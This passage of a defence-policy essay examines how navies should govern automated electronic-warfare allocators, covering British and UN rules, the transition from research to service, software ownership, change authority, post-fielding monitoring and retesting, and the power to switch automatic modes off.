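The author also warns that Australia is tightening its rules while its allies loosen theirs, and cites the US Army, which in February replaced detailed EW specifications with a broad statement of need. That change concerns how the Army buys equipment, but American weapons, including non-kinetic ones, must still use technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The Department of Defense scales this requirement to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which gives jammers some of the relief the author wants. Australia could copy that wording without giving up traceability.

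### British policy and the UN talks

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the British Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may be supervision in real time or control through limits that people set beforehand. So a British ship could use an automatic allocator without a veto for each launch, if officers had set its limits properly. The ministry also wants the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, which is a less strict requirement than Australia's. As a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, Britain must review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. An allocator that changes how a ship fights may well need such a review even if nobody calls it a weapon.

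The UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they seem not to cover a system that only jams and launches decoys, though they might cover one that also fires interceptors. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries had several safeguards removed from the latest draft, including requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably and that a person verify a target before a strike. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that in November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules without deciding whether they would be binding. A navy buying an allocator now should therefore plan around national rules.

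### From research project to service

An approved allocator still needs a military service to fund, operate and maintain it. Moving a system from a research organisation to such a service is called transition, and it often fails over funding. A research office pays for a demonstration and then moves on to other work. The service has to pay every year for new tables, tests and training, and it plans its budget about two years ahead. If no existing programme has room for the software, its adoption is delayed. The easiest route is to add it to a programme that already has money, as when the SPARTA assessment algorithms moved into SKCS.

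One aircrew decision aid shows how far a project can drift from its original purpose. Navy SBIR, the Navy's office for small-business research, asked companies for a decision support system that would let a single operator generate and manage jamming assignments, and share coverage between onboard and offboard equipment. The topic number, N04-174, suggests that the request dates from 2004. In response, GBL Systems of Camarillo, California, built the Electronic Combat Decision Support System for the EA-18G, the Navy's electronic warfare aircraft. The system used cooperating software agents that drew on expert knowledge. It was linked to the mission-planning software and advised the crew.

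US small-business research funding has three phases. The first tests an idea, the second builds a prototype, and Phase III covers any follow-on contract that the government pays for from other funds. A Phase III contract is therefore the usual sign that somebody wants the result. GBL's system received about $1.7 million in research money and about $21.2 million in Phase III contracts.

Those follow-on contracts came from a different customer, the F-35 Reprogramming Center West. The centre's staff prepare mission data files, which do for the F-35 fighter much of what a threat library does for a ship. They wanted GBL's decision aids and agents in the tools they use to write and test those files for the US Navy and foreign buyers. A system meant to help a crew assign jammers in flight therefore became mainly one that helps engineers on the ground prepare data.

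Navy SBIR published this account in 2024 as a success story, and the project did succeed financially. The office credits it with better decision aids in the Navy's fleet of EW aircraft, but names no EA-18G squadron that flies with the system and gives no test results. It also says that several other projects draw on the technology, including a flight demonstration of a decoy. The case is good evidence that research on automated EW can find a paying customer, but not that crews accepted an allocator's advice or that the advice was good. A reviewer who hears that a product "transitioned" should ask which unit uses it, for which task, and who pays for the next update.

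### Who owns the software, and who may change it

Under US small-business contracts, the company generally keeps its rights in the software, and for some years the government may use it but not pass it to a competitor. Those terms help small firms survive, but they can leave a navy dependent on one company to fix its allocator. SKCS doesn't have this problem because the government developed it. Bondar and Mande argue that private firms should build software this important but the military should own it.

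The White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That stops a supplier from quietly changing the objective function, but it doesn't enable the navy to change it, because a government can veto every update and still lack the source code, tools or staff to make one. The contract has to provide those separately. Pentagon buyers may not be learning this from one another. GAO reported that officials at four agencies, including Defense, said they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful terms on data rights or testing, because agency policy didn't require it.

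Rights to the threat data should be easier to settle, since most of it comes from the government's own intelligence agencies. The effectiveness table is harder because it mixes that intelligence with the supplier's trials and simulations. If the supplier treats the table as its property, the navy can't correct an entry during a war without asking. The recordings that ships make after fielding raise the same issue, because they are the best material for retraining and the supplier will want them.

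Changing the objective function can be as simple as editing one missile's value, and that can be enough to leave the missile unopposed. A navy could reasonably divide the authority like this:

| Change | Who decides | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, or a block on launches in one direction | Captain | Nothing, but the log records it |
| Choice between sets of values that engineers have already tested | Captain or task group commander | Nothing more |
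| New values at risk | Fleet headquarters, with legal advice | Engineers rerun the simulated raids |
| Effectiveness table | Programme office, on intelligence and trial evidence | Testers repeat the raids that include the affected threat |
| Limits that protect other ships and aircraft | Fleet headquarters, though a captain may override one in an emergency and must report it | Testers recheck every limit |
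| Solver, network or interfaces | Programme office | Testers repeat the full set, on the ship's equipment |

The supplier is not in the middle column. It can propose and write changes, but someone who answers for the ship has to accept them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since September 2026, that adds duties if the supplier's programmers use AI. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and the project must record which models, versions and significant datasets it used. The small program that blocks forbidden launches is presumably safety-critical.

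### Monitoring and retesting

Directive 3000.09 requires the service that owns a system to monitor it after fielding, and to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Compliance looks uneven. GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. This is partly excusable because some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that should help them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

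Monitoring starts with the log. It should record the inputs, table version and random seed that investigators need to reproduce a plan, as well as the mode, who chose it, and what the crew did with each recommendation. The Senate committee's draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Launches that the allocator proposes towards friendly ships and the separate checking program blocks are near misses that are easy to count. If they rise from two a year across the fleet to two a week, engineers should find out why before the checker fails to block one. The logs need protection, because an enemy could infer the objective function from them.

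Engagement results can also trigger retesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table gives a decoy an 80% chance of success, and the navy agrees to retest if it works five times or fewer in ten launches. If 80% is right, the navy would retest about 3% of the time. If the enemy has changed the missile and the true figure is 40%, it would retest about 83% of the time. Few ships will launch ten decoys against real missiles, so the fleet has to pool its results, and somebody has to judge from recordings whether each decoy worked. The receiver may give a quicker warning, since a rise in signals that match nothing in the library can show, before any missile arrives, that the enemy has changed something.

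When the navy changes the software, the Department of Defense requires enough testing to show that critical safety features have not degraded. The department pays particular attention to the system's operating states and how it moves between them. A new way of moving between states may require another operational test of the whole system. For example, an update that lets an allocator switch itself from advising to acting when it counts more than six missiles would be such a change, even if the matching algorithm stayed the same. This priority is sound, because a misunderstood mode led to the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

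There is also pressure to retest less. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which is relevant because some shipboard allocators will assign jammers against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also reports that approvers must weigh the risk of delay, accept clearances from other services facing the same threat, and issue interim approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised version in November.

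Delay should count as a risk, since slow testing can leave a ship with an outdated response for months. With an allocator, it is hard to judge which changes are material, because changing a single digit in an effectiveness table can reverse the plan in many raids. Instead of judging a change by the size of the edit, engineers should run the old and new versions through the same stored raids and count how many plans differ. If 3 plans in 10,000 differ, they can study all three, but if 3,000 differ, the new version is effectively a new system. Clearances from other services also need care, because tests at an inland army base don't show what a jammer or decoy does among merchant ships.

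### Authority to switch it off

The captain must be able to switch off the automatic mode at any time without asking permission, and the directive's requirement for clear procedures to deactivate functions supports this. Fleet headquarters, but not the supplier, should be able to order every ship back to decision support when one finds a fault, because they all run the same software.

Switching off the whole allocator can do more damage than the fault. In the earlier invented figures, the allocator's plan stopped a raid 80% of the time and the crew's own plan 60%. Suppose engineers discover that the allocator always fails against one mix of missiles, which makes up one raid in 20. If the allocator stays on, the ship stops 76% of raids. If it is switched off, the ship stops 60%. If the crew takes over only for the faulty mix, the ship stops 79%. If the fault endangers other ships, switching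 off the affected countermeasure may be right even when it weakens the ship's own defence. The controls should therefore let a crew switch off automated allocation for a single decoy type, direction or threat, and headquarters should have measurements of how well crews do without the software before it orders the whole fleet to switch it off.

Restoring the automatic mode should be harder than switching it off. One officer can switch it off on suspicion. Before it is restored after a fault, the programme office should show that it has found the cause, and that the corrected version passes both the raid that exposed the fault and the tests that the old version passed.
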